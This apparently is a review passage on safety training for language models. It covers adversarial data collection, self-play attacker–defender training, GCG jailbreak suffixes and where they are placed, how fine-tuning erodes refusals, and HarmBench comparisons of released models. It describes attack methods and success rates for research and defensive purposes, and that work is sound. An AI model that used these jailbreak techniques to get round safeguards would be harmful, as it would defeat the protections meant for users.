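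So updating helped even with the amount of data held fixed, but it took time. A developer who ran three rounds and compared the results with ordinary data would have concluded that adversarial collection was a waste of money. (It also cost about twice as much per example, although Wallace and colleagues calculate that it was still the better buy in the long run.)

The updated data were more varied as well as harder. When the researchers cut all three sets to the same size, the updated one contained 25,600 different word pairs, compared with 24,800 for the static set and 23,300 for the ordinary one. Its sentences were also longer and less similar to one another.

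Wallace and colleagues also used the same data to train ALBERT, a stronger model that no crowdworker had tried to fool, which gives an idea of how much specificity contributed. ALBERT's accuracy was 83.1% with the ordinary data, 84.6% with the static adversarial data and 85.8% with the updated data. The updated data led to 16% fewer errors than the ordinary data, compared with 26% fewer for the kind of model they had been collected against. Much of the benefit thus carried over to another model, and breadth or general difficulty can explain that, but a match with one model's quirks can't. However, the updated data's advantage over the static data shrank to 12 of the 979 test sentences, which could be chance.

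The experiment has two limits that matter for safety training. None of the data sets improved the models' accuracy on inference problems from other sources, so 20 rounds of updating made the models better only on the ten passages. The researchers also collected each data set only once. Their five seeds account for variation in training, but not for the chance that one group of about 100 crowdworkers wrote better sentences than another.

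### Attackers that learn against the defender

Newer methods shorten the rounds until the attacker and the defender learn at almost the same time. In *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three copies of a Qwen3 model take turns. One disguises harmful requests, another answers them, and a third judges the answers. The attacker's reward grows when its prompts defeat several different models and shrinks when a prompt resembles its earlier successes. The defender gets −1 for an unsafe answer, 0 for a bare refusal and 1 for a safe answer that is also helpful. The judge trains on labels that several other models choose by majority vote.

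After ten rounds, attack success on the 14-billion-parameter defender fell from 31.5% to 4.6% on the test set JailbreakBench, and from 13.9% to 4.4% on AIR-Bench. Tan and colleagues did not train a defender on a fixed set of attacks for comparison, but they did test how updating affects the attacker, using all four combinations of updating and the diversity penalty. The diversity score is 1 minus the average similarity of 1,000 generated prompts, so an attacker that repeats itself scores close to 0.

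| Attacker's training | Diversity | Success against Nemotron-Nano-8B | Success against Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating and penalty | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
| Updating only | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
| Penalty only | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
| Neither | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

Updating the target model raises the diversity of the attacker's prompts by 0.43 with the diversity penalty and by 0.51 without it. The penalty adds at most 0.15, even though its only purpose is to make the prompts varied. An attacker can repeat one successful attack against a fixed target, but if the target learns to resist that attack, the attacker has to find another.

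The repetitive attackers did best against the weaker of the two models and worst against the stronger one. If a developer had measured the attackers only by their success against Nemotron-Nano, the one that wrote nearly the same prompt 1,000 times would have looked like the best source of training data. (Without updating, both the defender and the judge stayed fixed, so a learning judge may deserve some of the credit.)

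A similar collapse appears in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). The method, Self-RedTeam, uses a single model as both attacker and defender. The model rewrites a request as a jailbreak, then answers the jailbreak without access to the reasoning behind it. A separate classifier judges the exchange, and each role gains what the other loses. Some requests are harmless, and the attacker also wins if it makes one look so suspicious that the defender refuses it. This discourages the defender from refusing everything.

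An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its prompts, while no tactic exceeded 30% of prompts in self-play.

Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, the defender answers every prompt safely. If some prompt got an unsafe answer, the attacker could send it every time, and the defender would then do better by refusing everything. The argument is sound, but it assumes that training reaches an equilibrium and that the classifier's labels are correct. In practice, the attacker's prompts must also stay close to the requests it receives, so the guarantee covers only those prompts.

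Unlike *TriPlay-RL*, this study includes a defender trained on a fixed set of prompts, without an active attacker. The table compares it with a defender trained through self-play, when both are also trained on ordinary examples to preserve helpfulness. Each cell lists the attack success rate with fixed prompts first, then the rate with self-play.

| | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
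| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.5% / 53.9% | 32.8% / 33.0% | 19.3% / 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6% / 48.9% | 21.4% / 22.2% | 15.9% / 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.5% / 37.2% | 10.4% / 10.6% | 8.4% / 6.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% / 21.4% | 23.0% / 23.9% | 13.7% / 14.4% |

Self-play lowers attack success on WildJailbreak for all four models, by 4.5 to 13.3 points. It makes no difference on DAN, and on HarmBench attack success falls in some cases and rises in others. The attacker rewrites requests from WildJailbreak's training data, so this may be another case in which a data set looks best on the test most similar to it.

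Training on fixed prompts also accounts for most of the improvement over the original models. Before any of this training, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model 74.2% of the time. Training on fixed prompts lowered that rate by 23.7 percentage points, and self-play lowered it by another 13.3.

Self-play has a larger advantage over fixed prompts when training omits the ordinary examples. On the 14-billion-parameter model, it cuts attack success on WildJailbreak to 27.2%, compared with 51.4% for fixed prompts, and on DAN to 4.0%, compared with 12.2%. But both versions lose much of their general helpfulness. Their AlpacaEval 2 score falls from 36.9 to between 21 and 23, a drop few developers would accept. For Llama, self-play without ordinary examples also raises the refusal rate on harmless jailbreak-style prompts from 1.6% to 14.8%, while fixed prompts raise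 it only to 4.8%.

Even where self-play does better, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of updating the data. According to the paper's appendix, the fixed set contains only undisguised requests, both harmful and harmless. In self-play, the attacker rewrites half of the requests and the defender sees the other half unchanged. The defender seems to answer the same number of prompts in both cases, but only the self-play defender trains on jailbreaks. The WildJailbreak results in *WildTeaming at Scale* showed that training on undisguised requests gives little protection against disguised ones. A fixed collection of jailbreaks might therefore have done as well as self-play.

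### Whether the prompts or the procedure deserve the credit

Attacks from self-play, like the prompts of any automated attacker, are both data and part of a procedure, so whether to credit the data or the procedure depends partly on what a developer wants to know. A developer deciding whether to download a file of attacks needs to know how much the prompts help on their own, while one deciding whether to run an attacker throughout training needs to know how much the procedure adds.

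An experiment could answer both questions. A team would save every attack from a self-play run, then train a second copy of the original model on those attacks in the same order, with the same loss. The only difference would be that the attacks were written to exploit the first model's failures rather than the second's. If the second model became as safe as the first, developers could share the saved attacks and train without an attacker. If it ended up less safe, the gap would measure how much it helps to have an attacker that adapts to the model being trained.

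The two defenders should start with different seeds, or preferably from different pretraining runs. Otherwise they might fail on nearly the same prompts, as Chang and colleagues' models did when only the order of their safety examples differed. The saved attacks would then work almost as well against the second defender as against the first. The ALBERT test is a rough version of this experiment, and much of the benefit remained after the model changed.

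A developer could also use *Rainbow Teaming*'s grid to test how much it helps to match the red-team data to the current model. Filling the grid once against the original model and once against the retrained one would produce two sets with the same number of prompts and the same categories. Training on each set and comparing the results would show the effect of the closer match, since the quantity and most of the breadth would be the same.

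Until someone runs such tests, the evidence on safety remains indirect. Wallace and colleagues compare updated and static adversarial data in equal amounts, but they test language inference rather than safety. Liu and colleagues use an equal number of fixed prompts, but the fixed prompts are easier. The main results of *MART* and *TriPlay-RL* include no fixed-data control for the defender. They show that repeated attack and retraining can make a model much safer, but a large and varied fixed set might have achieved much of the same improvement.

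### Whether the defender can keep up

Updating takes computing power, and attackers can buy more of it too. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) measured how attackers and defenders each benefit from more computing power. They worked mostly with classifiers, such as spam detectors, because an attack on a classifier has clearly succeeded when the model mislabels an example it had labelled correctly before. Their Pythia models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters.

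The training loop resembles the ones above. In each round, the researchers use GCG to create 200 new attacks against the current model and add them to a pool. The model then trains on 1,000 examples, some from the pool and some ordinary. On several tasks, attack success fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. The paper's main experiments don't include a model that keeps training on the first round's attacks, so they can't show how much of the drop required new attacks.

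Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more computing power that the total was higher. A developer who is short of attack examples would therefore prefer the larger model, while one who is short of computing power would prefer the smaller.

To compare attack with defence, Howe and colleagues calculated how much computing power an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after a given amount of adversarial training. For a model of fixed size, the relationship is roughly

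$$C_{\text{attack}} \propto C_{\text{defence}}^{\,s}, \qquad s < 1$$

If $s$ were 0.5, doubling the defender's computing power would make the attacker need only about 41% more, and the defender would have to quadruple its computing power to double what the attacker needs. In every case studied, $s$ was below 1, so the attacker gained when both sides doubled their computing power.

This concerns how fast each side's compute needs grow, not which side needs more. A developer trains a model once, while an attacker who uses GCG has to optimise a new string for each example. When defenders used the same amount of compute, larger models also took more compute to attack. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, defence could eventually take less compute than attack for large enough models. That extrapolates well beyond their data, and chat models can fail in many more ways than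 a spam filter.

All of these rounds used one attack, GCG, which places its string at the end of the text. The resulting robustness carried over to BEAST, a weaker attack that also adds a string at the end. When the researchers moved the GCG string slightly earlier, to 90% of the way through the text, the large models kept most of their robustness and the small ones kept much less. When they moved it to the beginning, no model of any size was reliably protected, although they ran this test with only one seed. The prompts in the pool were new in every round and closely matched the current model's failures, but they never included a string at the beginning.

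## Whether refusal survives later training

A model often goes through more training after its last round of red-teaming. Its developer may teach it mathematics, or a customer may fine-tune it on legal documents. Neither has any reason to include harmful requests, but the training can still remove most of the model's refusals. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train Mistral-7B-Instruct on safety comparisons until it gave harmful answers to only 0.06% of AdvBench requests. After they fine-tuned it on everyday instructions from Alpaca, the rate rose to 75.4%.

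The later training involves little or no red-team data, so it is a good place to look for effects of the algorithm. But the data a model saw earlier could also influence how much of its tendency to refuse it loses.

### Six objectives on harmless data

In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in six ways on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), engineering, law and cybersecurity. They used SFT, DPO, ORPO and three other methods. KL-regularised tuning adds a drift penalty like PPO's to ordinary fine-tuning. Conditional tuning puts a label such as "safe" before the prompt, both in training and in use. Inoculation prompting adds a request for some bad behaviour to half of the training prompts, in the hope that the model will show it only on request.

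The researchers tested each model with five simple jailbreaks. They report that the six training objectives lead to similar attack success rates after 25,000 to 50,000 tokens (words or word fragments) of training, but that the rates diverge after 200,000 to 400,000. Models trained with SFT and DPO lose the most robustness, and those trained with ORPO and KL-regularised tuning lose the least. After training on 800,000 tokens of GSM8K, the ORPO model had an attack success rate of 8.7%.

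A limit on how far the model moves could produce this pattern. Harmless examples contain nothing about refusing, but training on them changes the same weights that produce refusals. Suppose that a model refuses 95% of harmful prompts, and that later training lowers the log-odds of refusal by an amount $s$ that grows with the distance the weights move:

$$\text{refusal rate} = \sigma(2.94 - s)$$

The refusal rate is still 90% at $s = 0.75$ and 81% at $s = 1.5$, but falls to 49% at $s = 3$. Two objectives that move the weights at different speeds therefore produce similar refusal rates at first and diverge later.

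A model can also stay close to its starting point by learning very little, which is a problem for this explanation. The ORPO model with the 8.7% attack success rate solved 60.0% of the GSM8K problems. With inoculation prompting, the model had a 9.3% attack success rate and solved 73.5%. The difference in safety is too small to mean anything, but the difference in mathematics is large. Vennemeyer and colleagues also describe the gains from KL-regularised tuning as more conservative. A fair comparison would stop each run when it reached the same task score, then measure attack success.

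The paper's averages fit its account poorly. Averaged over all training lengths and all five jailbreaks, attack success after GSM8K training was 6.8% with ORPO, 8.5% with SFT, 9.1% with DPO and 11.5% with KL-regularised tuning. If the objectives start out about equal, KL-regularised tuning must have been less safe than SFT at some of the longer training lengths to have the highest average. On the other three subjects, the six averages lie within 1.6 points, and each has a 95% interval of nearly 2 points on either side. ORPO's advantage on GSM8K is probably real, but the general ranking is not well established.

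The weight on the KL penalty was only 0.001, so it may have done little. The paper's formula subtracts the penalty from the loss, which would reward drift, but this is probably a notation error because the KL-regularised models' answers to personality questions hardly changed. ORPO has no reference model, so its loss doesn't measure how far the model has moved. Vennemeyer and colleagues hypothesise that its imitation term anchors the model.

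The training data also differed slightly. The rejected answers for DPO and ORPO included unsafe ones, so models trained with those two objectives got some safety training that the SFT models did not. The fairest comparison is therefore between ORPO and DPO, and ORPO's average on GSM8K is 2.3 points lower than DPO's.

Other methods suggest that a model can learn the task without losing as much safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026) restricts updates to preserve the internal structure behind refusals. Ordinary LoRA tuning on GSM8K substantially weakened the safety of both models tested, while the restricted updates preserved much more of it and still gave competitive math scores.

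### Training on the model's own answers

The strongest evidence that the algorithm matters comes from comparisons between SFT and reinforcement learning. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen chat models on one task at a time and measured how much their performance fell on other tasks, including two safety test sets. For reinforcement learning, they used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. For SFT, they trained the models on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

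These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in percentage points. A negative loss is a small gain.

| Task in training | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

GRPO improved performance more than SFT on two of the three tasks and caused almost no loss elsewhere, so its better retention isn't explained by less learning. However, the losses are averaged across safety, mathematics and other skills, so they don't show how much of SFT's loss was in safety.

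Chen and colleagues then looked for the part of GRPO that limits forgetting. Removing its KL penalty changed little, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions. Models trained with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that doesn't compare answers within a group, learned less but forgot almost as little. That left the source of the training answers, which the researchers tested using SFT. Models still forgot a lot when trained on correct answers they had written before training. When they wrote new answers at the start of every pass through the data, they forgot little or nothing and reached a similar task score.

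Their explanation starts from what each method minimises. If $\pi^*$ is the ideal model for the task, then

$$\text{SFT: } \min_\pi\ \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi), \qquad \text{reinforcement learning: } \min_\pi\ \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

SFT averages over the ideal model's answers, so it has to raise the probability of all of them, including ones the current model would hardly ever write. This may make unrelated behaviour less likely. Reinforcement learning averages over the model's own answers and mostly shifts probability among things it already writes. In a simulation with two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task, SFT lost 12% of the overlap with the old curve while learning the new one, and reinforcement learning left the old curve largely intact. With only one curve, reinforcement learning did slightly worse, losing 70% of the overlap compared with SFT's 64%.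 The argument therefore depends on language models being more like the two-curve case.

*RL's Razor* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It finds that a model forgets more the further training moves it from the original model, as measured by KL divergence on the new task. Two algorithms that trained on answers sampled from the model during training reached the same score on science questions as SFT and SimPO, which trained on fixed answers, but with a much smaller divergence. One of the two used no bad answers, so learning from mistakes can't explain the difference. Chen and colleagues found that the link between divergence and forgetting didn't always hold in their experiments.

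### What a model learned earlier

A better algorithm for later training doesn't help a developer whose customers choose how to fine-tune the model. The developer can still control the earlier training, and several experiments test how much it matters by holding the later training fixed.

Guan and colleagues compared DPO with steering and found that harmless fine-tuning removed some of DPO's advantage, though DPO usually still did better. Zhang and colleagues kept the training method the same and varied only the safety answers. They fine-tuned base models on 9,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful prompts. The harmful prompts were paired either with stock refusals or with answers that explain what is wrong with the particular request. They then fine-tuned each model on 10,000 harmless examples. The table shows the share of harmful answers on AdvBench before and after this second fine-tuning.

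| | Stock refusals | Answers specific to the request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9% → 79.8% | 35.1% → 60.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9% → 86.5% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% → 74.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |

The researchers argue that a stock refusal is easy to learn and easy to overwrite. Models learned it within about 100 steps, as fast as they learned to answer every harmful prompt with an unrelated fixed sentence. After later training on harmless data, all three models were safer by 16 to 19 points if they had been trained on specific answers instead. But for Mistral and Qwen, most of that advantage existed before the harmless training, and Qwen lost more with specific answers (30 points) than with stock refusals (26). Only Llama clearly lost less with specific answers, which also held up better when the researchers trained it further on GSM8K.

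Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, intervened earlier, changing only the end of pretraining. They took a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model after 49 billion tokens of pretraining and continued on 500 million tokens of one kind of text. One version got ordinary web text. Another got safety text, which consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of those drafts. All versions then went through the same SFT, which included refusals, and the same DPO on UltraFeedback, a general set of helpfulness preferences. The table shows the average refusal rate on three sets of harmful requests, over three seeds.

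| Text added at the end of pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6% | 49.8% | 37.8 |
| Web text | 89.5% | 57.3% | 32.2 |
| Safety text | 88.2% | 64.2% | 24.0 |

A developer who tested these models after SFT would have seen no reason to prefer the one with safety text. The 8-point difference in how much refusal they later lost is an effect of data, because the SFT and DPO stages were identical. A gap also appeared when the researchers used GRPO to train the models to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The web version lost 16.9 points of refusal and the safety version lost 6.1. Both learned the task about equally well (59.4% and 58.7% correct), so the safety version's smaller loss can't be explained by it having learned less.

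How far the weights moved can't easily explain the result either. In a check on one seed, DPO moved both models' weights equally far, yet one model lost more of its refusals. The formula above is therefore too simple, because it treats refusal as depending only on that distance. A model's earlier training seems to affect how much refusal it loses when its weights move a given distance.

With the safety text, the model also kept more of its tendency to refuse harmless or borderline requests, and a classifier for harmful content found at most a weak difference between the two versions. The safety text therefore seems to have preserved refusal in general. Its content mattered, since filtered web text and mathematics gave no protection. But synthetic textbooks did nearly as well as safety text overall, which is hard to explain if the model needs to read about harm.

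The advantage also shrank with more pretraining, from 9.1 points after 49 billion tokens (on a slightly different set of prompts) to 3.0 after 504 billion and 0.5 after 4 trillion. By then, the web version still refused about 85% of harmful requests after DPO. Five hundred million tokens are a tiny share of 4 trillion, so a larger amount might still work, but these results give no reason to expect the same small addition to help a fully trained model. The researchers also did only one training run with each kind of text. Their three seeds cover only the later stages, so they don't capture the variation between pretraining runs, which Chang and colleagues found to be considerable. Repeating the experiment on Pythia, another 1-billion-parameter model, gave a larger gap in the same direction (25.3 points lost against 10.5).

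Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mid-Training*, added safety data between pretraining and SFT in larger models. They had Qwen3 base models write notes and reasoning about harmful and ordinary prompts, covering what the user wants and what an answer might lead to. A judge model filtered this text, and each base model trained on about 200 million tokens of it. The models then went through SFT on about 10,000 general examples with no harmful prompts. During SFT, attack success rose from 8.4% to 11.2% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, from 6.6% to 7.6% at 4 billion, and from 4.9% to 5.1% at 8 billion. Without the extra safety stage, attack success after general SFT was 26.3%, 13.6% and 11.6%, respectively.

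The safety also largely survived GRPO. On the 4-billion-parameter model, leaving safety prompts and rewards out of GRPO lowered the final safety score by 1.4 points with the extra stage and by 13.2 without it. The main tables don't include variation between seeds, but the 13.2-point drop suggests that training on the model's own answers doesn't protect refusals by itself.

Adding safety data early isn't enough to make safety last. Models trained on two alternative collections of early safety text, both several times larger, had attack success rates between 14.5% and 37.1% after general SFT, no better than models with no early safety text. The general SFT in this experiment was also unusually mild, because its examples used the same reasoning format as the extra stage and the model had written the reasoning itself. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the reasoning instead, average attack success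 over three mixtures of SFT data was about 3 points higher at every size, consistent with the finding that a model forgets less when it trains on its own answers.

### Algorithm, data or stage

The same loss can protect refusals or destroy them, depending on the data. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared six fine-tuning methods on four safety-trained models in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, first for removing the models' safety and then for restoring it. ORPO was the most effective at removing it, although it gave the lowest attack success in the GSM8K experiment. Both results are possible because ORPO favours whichever answers the data mark as preferred. DPO was the best at restoring safety, but it made the models somewhat less useful. Some models were harder to change than others, and repeated rounds of removal and repair left traces, so a model's history also mattered here.

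*Safety Mid-Training* includes a test meant to isolate the effect of the stage at which data are introduced. The researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter base model on the same reasoning data in two ways, and attack success was 22.8% after SFT and 7.5% after mid-training. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the stage, but in both cases the data came directly after pretraining, so it must come from how the training ran. Mid-training computes its loss on every token, including the prompt, whereas SFT usually counts only the answer, and settings such as the learning rate may also have differed. By the definitions used here, the 15-point difference is an effect of the algorithm.

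Lu and colleagues ran a cleaner test of whether the training stage matters. They gave two models the same safety text and the same filtered web text, 500 million tokens of each, in opposite orders. DPO lowered refusal by an average of 21 points when the safety text came last and 36 points when it came first, which is about as much as if the model had never seen the safety text. Because the data and algorithm were identical, the order accounts for the whole 15-point difference. Order may not be a separate kind of cause, however, because the web text that followed the safety text probably weakened its effect before SFT began, much as harmless fine-tuning weakens refusal afterwards.

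## What comparisons of released models can show

Most claims about why one company's model is safer than another's rest on tests of the finished models. Researchers send the same jailbreaks to both and count the harmful answers. This can show which model is safer against those jailbreaks, but not why, because the companies usually use different red-team data, training algorithms, pretraining text and model sizes. Random variation in pretraining can also give two otherwise identical models different weaknesses.

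Companies also have different policies on what to refuse, so an answer that counts as a failure in the test may be one that the developer wanted the model to give. And many companies run filters, separate programs that check the prompt before the model sees it or the answer before the user does. With a filter on the answers, an attack succeeds only if the model complies and the filter misses it:

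$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{model complies}) \times P(\text{filter misses} \mid \text{model complies})$$

Suppose company A's model complies with 60% of a set of jailbreaks, and its filter catches 90% of those answers. Company B has no filter, but its model complies with only 10% of the jailbreaks. Attacks succeed 6% of the time on A's product and 10% on B's, although B's safety training worked far better.

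### Model families in HarmBench

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the test set of the same name, is the best-known comparison of this kind. It tested 18 attack methods on 33 models, 24 open and nine closed. Earlier papers on automated attacks had used at least nine different test setups. They had not standardised the length of the model's answer, which could change the attacks' measured success rate by up to 30%.

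Across six families of models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, attack success varied a great deal between families but hardly varied with size within a family, such as the Llama 2 chat models. This pattern agrees with the attackers' own ratings in Anthropic's 2022 experiment, though not with the reward model's scores. Mazeika and colleagues write that it "suggests that training data and algorithms are far more important than model size".

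The claim about size is reasonably well supported, because models in one family share most of their training data and methods. But the researchers name data and algorithms together, and the comparison does not separate their effects. The phrase "training data and algorithms" covers whatever differs between families apart from size, including the pretraining text and the design of the network.

The effect of model size also depends on how the researchers define a successful attack. For most requests, an attack succeeds if the model clearly tries to help, so a small model doesn't count as safer just because the instructions it gives are wrong. For requests for copyrighted text, an attack succeeds only if the answer contains the actual text. These attacks succeeded more often against the largest models, probably because the small ones couldn't recite the text.

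The developers' policies affect the comparison too. The researchers had GPT-4 summarise the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, then wrote 510 harmful requests using the summary as a guide. They tried to leave out requests that many people might make for innocent reasons. A model whose developer has different rules is still tested against the rules of these four companies. On average, attack success was similar across most kinds of harm, but individual models differed substantially in which kinds they were weak against. Those differences could reflect their developers' policies as easily as their training.

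Mazeika and colleagues also trained a model of their own, R2D2, the one that past-tense questions later defeated. They started with the base version of Mistral-7B and a pool of 180 harmful requests, each with a string of characters attached. At each of 500 steps, they used GCG to improve eight of the strings against the current model and then minimised

$$-\log\big(1-\pi_\theta(t\mid x)\big)\;-\;\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{refusal}}\mid x)\;+\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

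Here $x$ is a request with its string and $t$ is the harmful text the string is meant to produce. The first term makes that text less likely, the second makes a fixed refusal more likely, and the third trains on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful.

GCG attacks succeeded against R2D2 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and 30.2% for the 13-billion one. That comparison isn't controlled, since Meta's models have a different base. Zephyr 7B is a better comparison because it shares R2D2's base model and much of its training code. R2D2 was more robust than Zephyr against every attack, but its advantage was smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as those that use a language model to rewrite the prompt.

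Safety training can make a large difference when model size and the base model stay the same. But R2D2 introduced constantly updated attacks and a new loss at the same time, so its results don't show how much each contributed. An earlier team got poor results from training on a fixed set of attacks, but it also used a simpler method, so its results don't separate the two effects either. Training with R2D2's loss on a fixed set of attacks would show how much the updating contributed, and plain supervised fine-tuning on the updated attacks would show how much the loss contributed.

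### Newer models and benchmark exposure

HarmBench is public, so a model may score well partly because its developers trained on it. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to rule this out in *SoK*, a survey with its own experiments. They ran 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025, using 200 HarmBench requests, then repeated the test on nine of the models with new requests chosen to overlap as little as possible with HarmBench. The table shows attack success averaged over the 13 attacks.

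| | HarmBench | New requests |
|---|---|---|
| **Older:** GPT-3.5 Turbo (closed) | 59% | 46% |
| Mistral-7B (open) | 62% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (open) | 57% | 52% |
| Llama-3-8B (open) | 42% | 36% |
| **Newer:** DeepSeek-V3 (open) | 62% | 61% |
| Qwen3-235B (open) | 62% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-Max (closed) | 35% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (closed) | 24% | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (closed) | 23% | 22% |
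| o1-mini (closed) | 17% | 26% |

Xu and colleagues report that attack success on newer models is 40.2 percentage points lower on HarmBench and 36.0 points lower on the new requests. These figures compare only two of the weaker older models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, with two of the safest newer ones, o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Across all nine models that took both tests, attack success on the newer ones is 15 points lower on HarmBench but only 6 points lower on the new requests. The newer models may have benefited from exposure to HarmBench, which would explain the smaller gap on unfamiliar requests, though the new requests may also differ in other ways.

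In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on HarmBench itself. Attack success fell by 27.9 points on HarmBench and by 26.1 points on the new requests. Attack success on HarmBench still averaged 32.1% for the fine-tuned models, compared with 19.8% for the two newer models. They conclude that exposure helps but can't account for the whole improvement.

However, the fine-tuning result weakens the test with new requests. That test can reveal exposure to HarmBench only if training on HarmBench helps much less on other requests, and here it helped almost as much. A newer model trained on HarmBench would therefore do well on both sets, so the 36-point gap can't rule out such training. A better argument that exposure doesn't explain the whole difference is that fine-tuning reproduced only 28 of the 40 points. But Xu and colleagues fine-tuned two small models,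 and a better method or more data might have reproduced the rest.

If training on HarmBench makes a model refuse other harmful requests, then HarmBench is useful red-team data and the improvement is real. But both tests used the same 13 attacks, and the ways these disguise harmful requests may have been familiar to the newer models. Fine-tuning on HarmBench may also have made the older models refuse too often, but the account of the experiment gives no over-refusal rate.

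The numbers also call for some caution. All 13 results for the fine-tuned Qwen on new requests are identical to those for the fine-tuned Mistral on HarmBench, so one set is probably a copying error. The unaffected results show drops of 20 points for Qwen on HarmBench and 18 for Mistral on the new requests. That still suggests training on HarmBench helps with other requests, but the 27.9 and 26.1 may not both be right. Two of the paper's tables also give different figures for the unmodified models, and with the figures in the table above, the 36-point gap would be 32. Qwen2.5 is also counted as a model from before HarmBench, although HarmBench came out in early 2024 and Qwen2.5's technical report dates from December of that year.

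Age may not explain the differences in safety between these models. The two newer open models are no safer than most of the older ones. All the improvement is in the four newer closed models, which people can use only through a company's own service. The paper lists "guardrails" among the alignment methods for Gemini, Claude and o1-mini, the three safest models.

Filters could produce differences this large without any change in training. Xu and colleagues also measured the share of successful attacks that each of several defences stops. Applying their figures for Llama Guard, a separate classifier, to Mistral-7B's results lowers its average attack success from 62% to about 21%, roughly the level of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Llama Guard also served as a second judge of the answers, which may exaggerate its measured effect. But Hidden State Guard, a classifier that reads a model's internal activations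 and blocks suspicious prompts, brings the average down to about 7%. The researchers tested whether these defences reduced performance on mathematics and logic problems, which wouldn't show whether they block harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Xu and colleagues credit the newer models' robustness mainly to better data curation, several stages of alignment, and red-teaming, but none of their experiments varies any of these factors. They present this explanation as a conclusion, though elsewhere they call a similar one a hypothesis. Repeated red-teaming may well have helped, as the experiments with updated data suggest. The paper lists the alignment method as undisclosed for two of the ten models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen3-235B, so the comparison can't establish what kind of training each model had.

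### Credit for preference training

Another comparison of released models seems to favour the algorithm. In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) used GCG to attack 13 open models. Six, from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, had gone through preference training for safety with RLHF or DPO, while the other seven had not. They measured how much the GCG string raised the share of harmful answers to 25 requests.

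Strings that GCG optimised on other models had almost no effect on the six preference-trained models. Attacking these models directly was often hard too. After up to 24 hours of optimisation against the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the strings raised harmful answers by only 4 points on average. After 100 optimisation steps, the increase was zero for the smaller Llama 2 chat model and one of the Starling models, but at least 40 points for several models trained only with supervised fine-tuning.

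Meade and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 base model on ordinary user prompts with answers written by the Llama 2 chat model. The resulting model refused plain harmful requests more reliably than Starling did, but the GCG attack broke it easily. A model can therefore copy a robust model's answers without becoming robust. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training algorithm, because the fine-tuned model learned from public conversations, not the red-team prompts that Meta had collected for Llama 2 chat.

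Meade and colleagues point out that several of the preference-trained models had also been through extensive human red-teaming. The companies that could afford RLHF could also afford better red-team data, so the two tend to come together in released models. (One fine-tuned model, OpenChat-3.5, also resisted strings optimised on other models, so preference training isn't necessary for that kind of resistance.)

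The study held the data fixed in only one test. The researchers trained a 1.3-billion-parameter Llama model on Anthropic's helpfulness and red-team comparisons, once with SFT and once with DPO. GCG broke both models equally quickly and raised harmful answers by similar amounts, so the advantage of preference training disappeared when the data were the same.

This result shows that DPO by itself doesn't guarantee robustness to GCG, but it doesn't show that the algorithm made no difference to the larger models. Meade and colleagues suggest that their small model or its training data may not have been enough for DPO to work properly, and they acknowledge that data and scale may matter as well as the method. Repeating the comparison with a 7-billion-parameter model and a large set of jailbreaks would test their main result much better.

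In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) compared 24 open models and found that the safety-training method was the strongest single predictor of how easily refusal could be removed. But every model in their GRPO group belongs to the Qwen3 family, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from that of the developer.

### The AI Security Institute's comparisons

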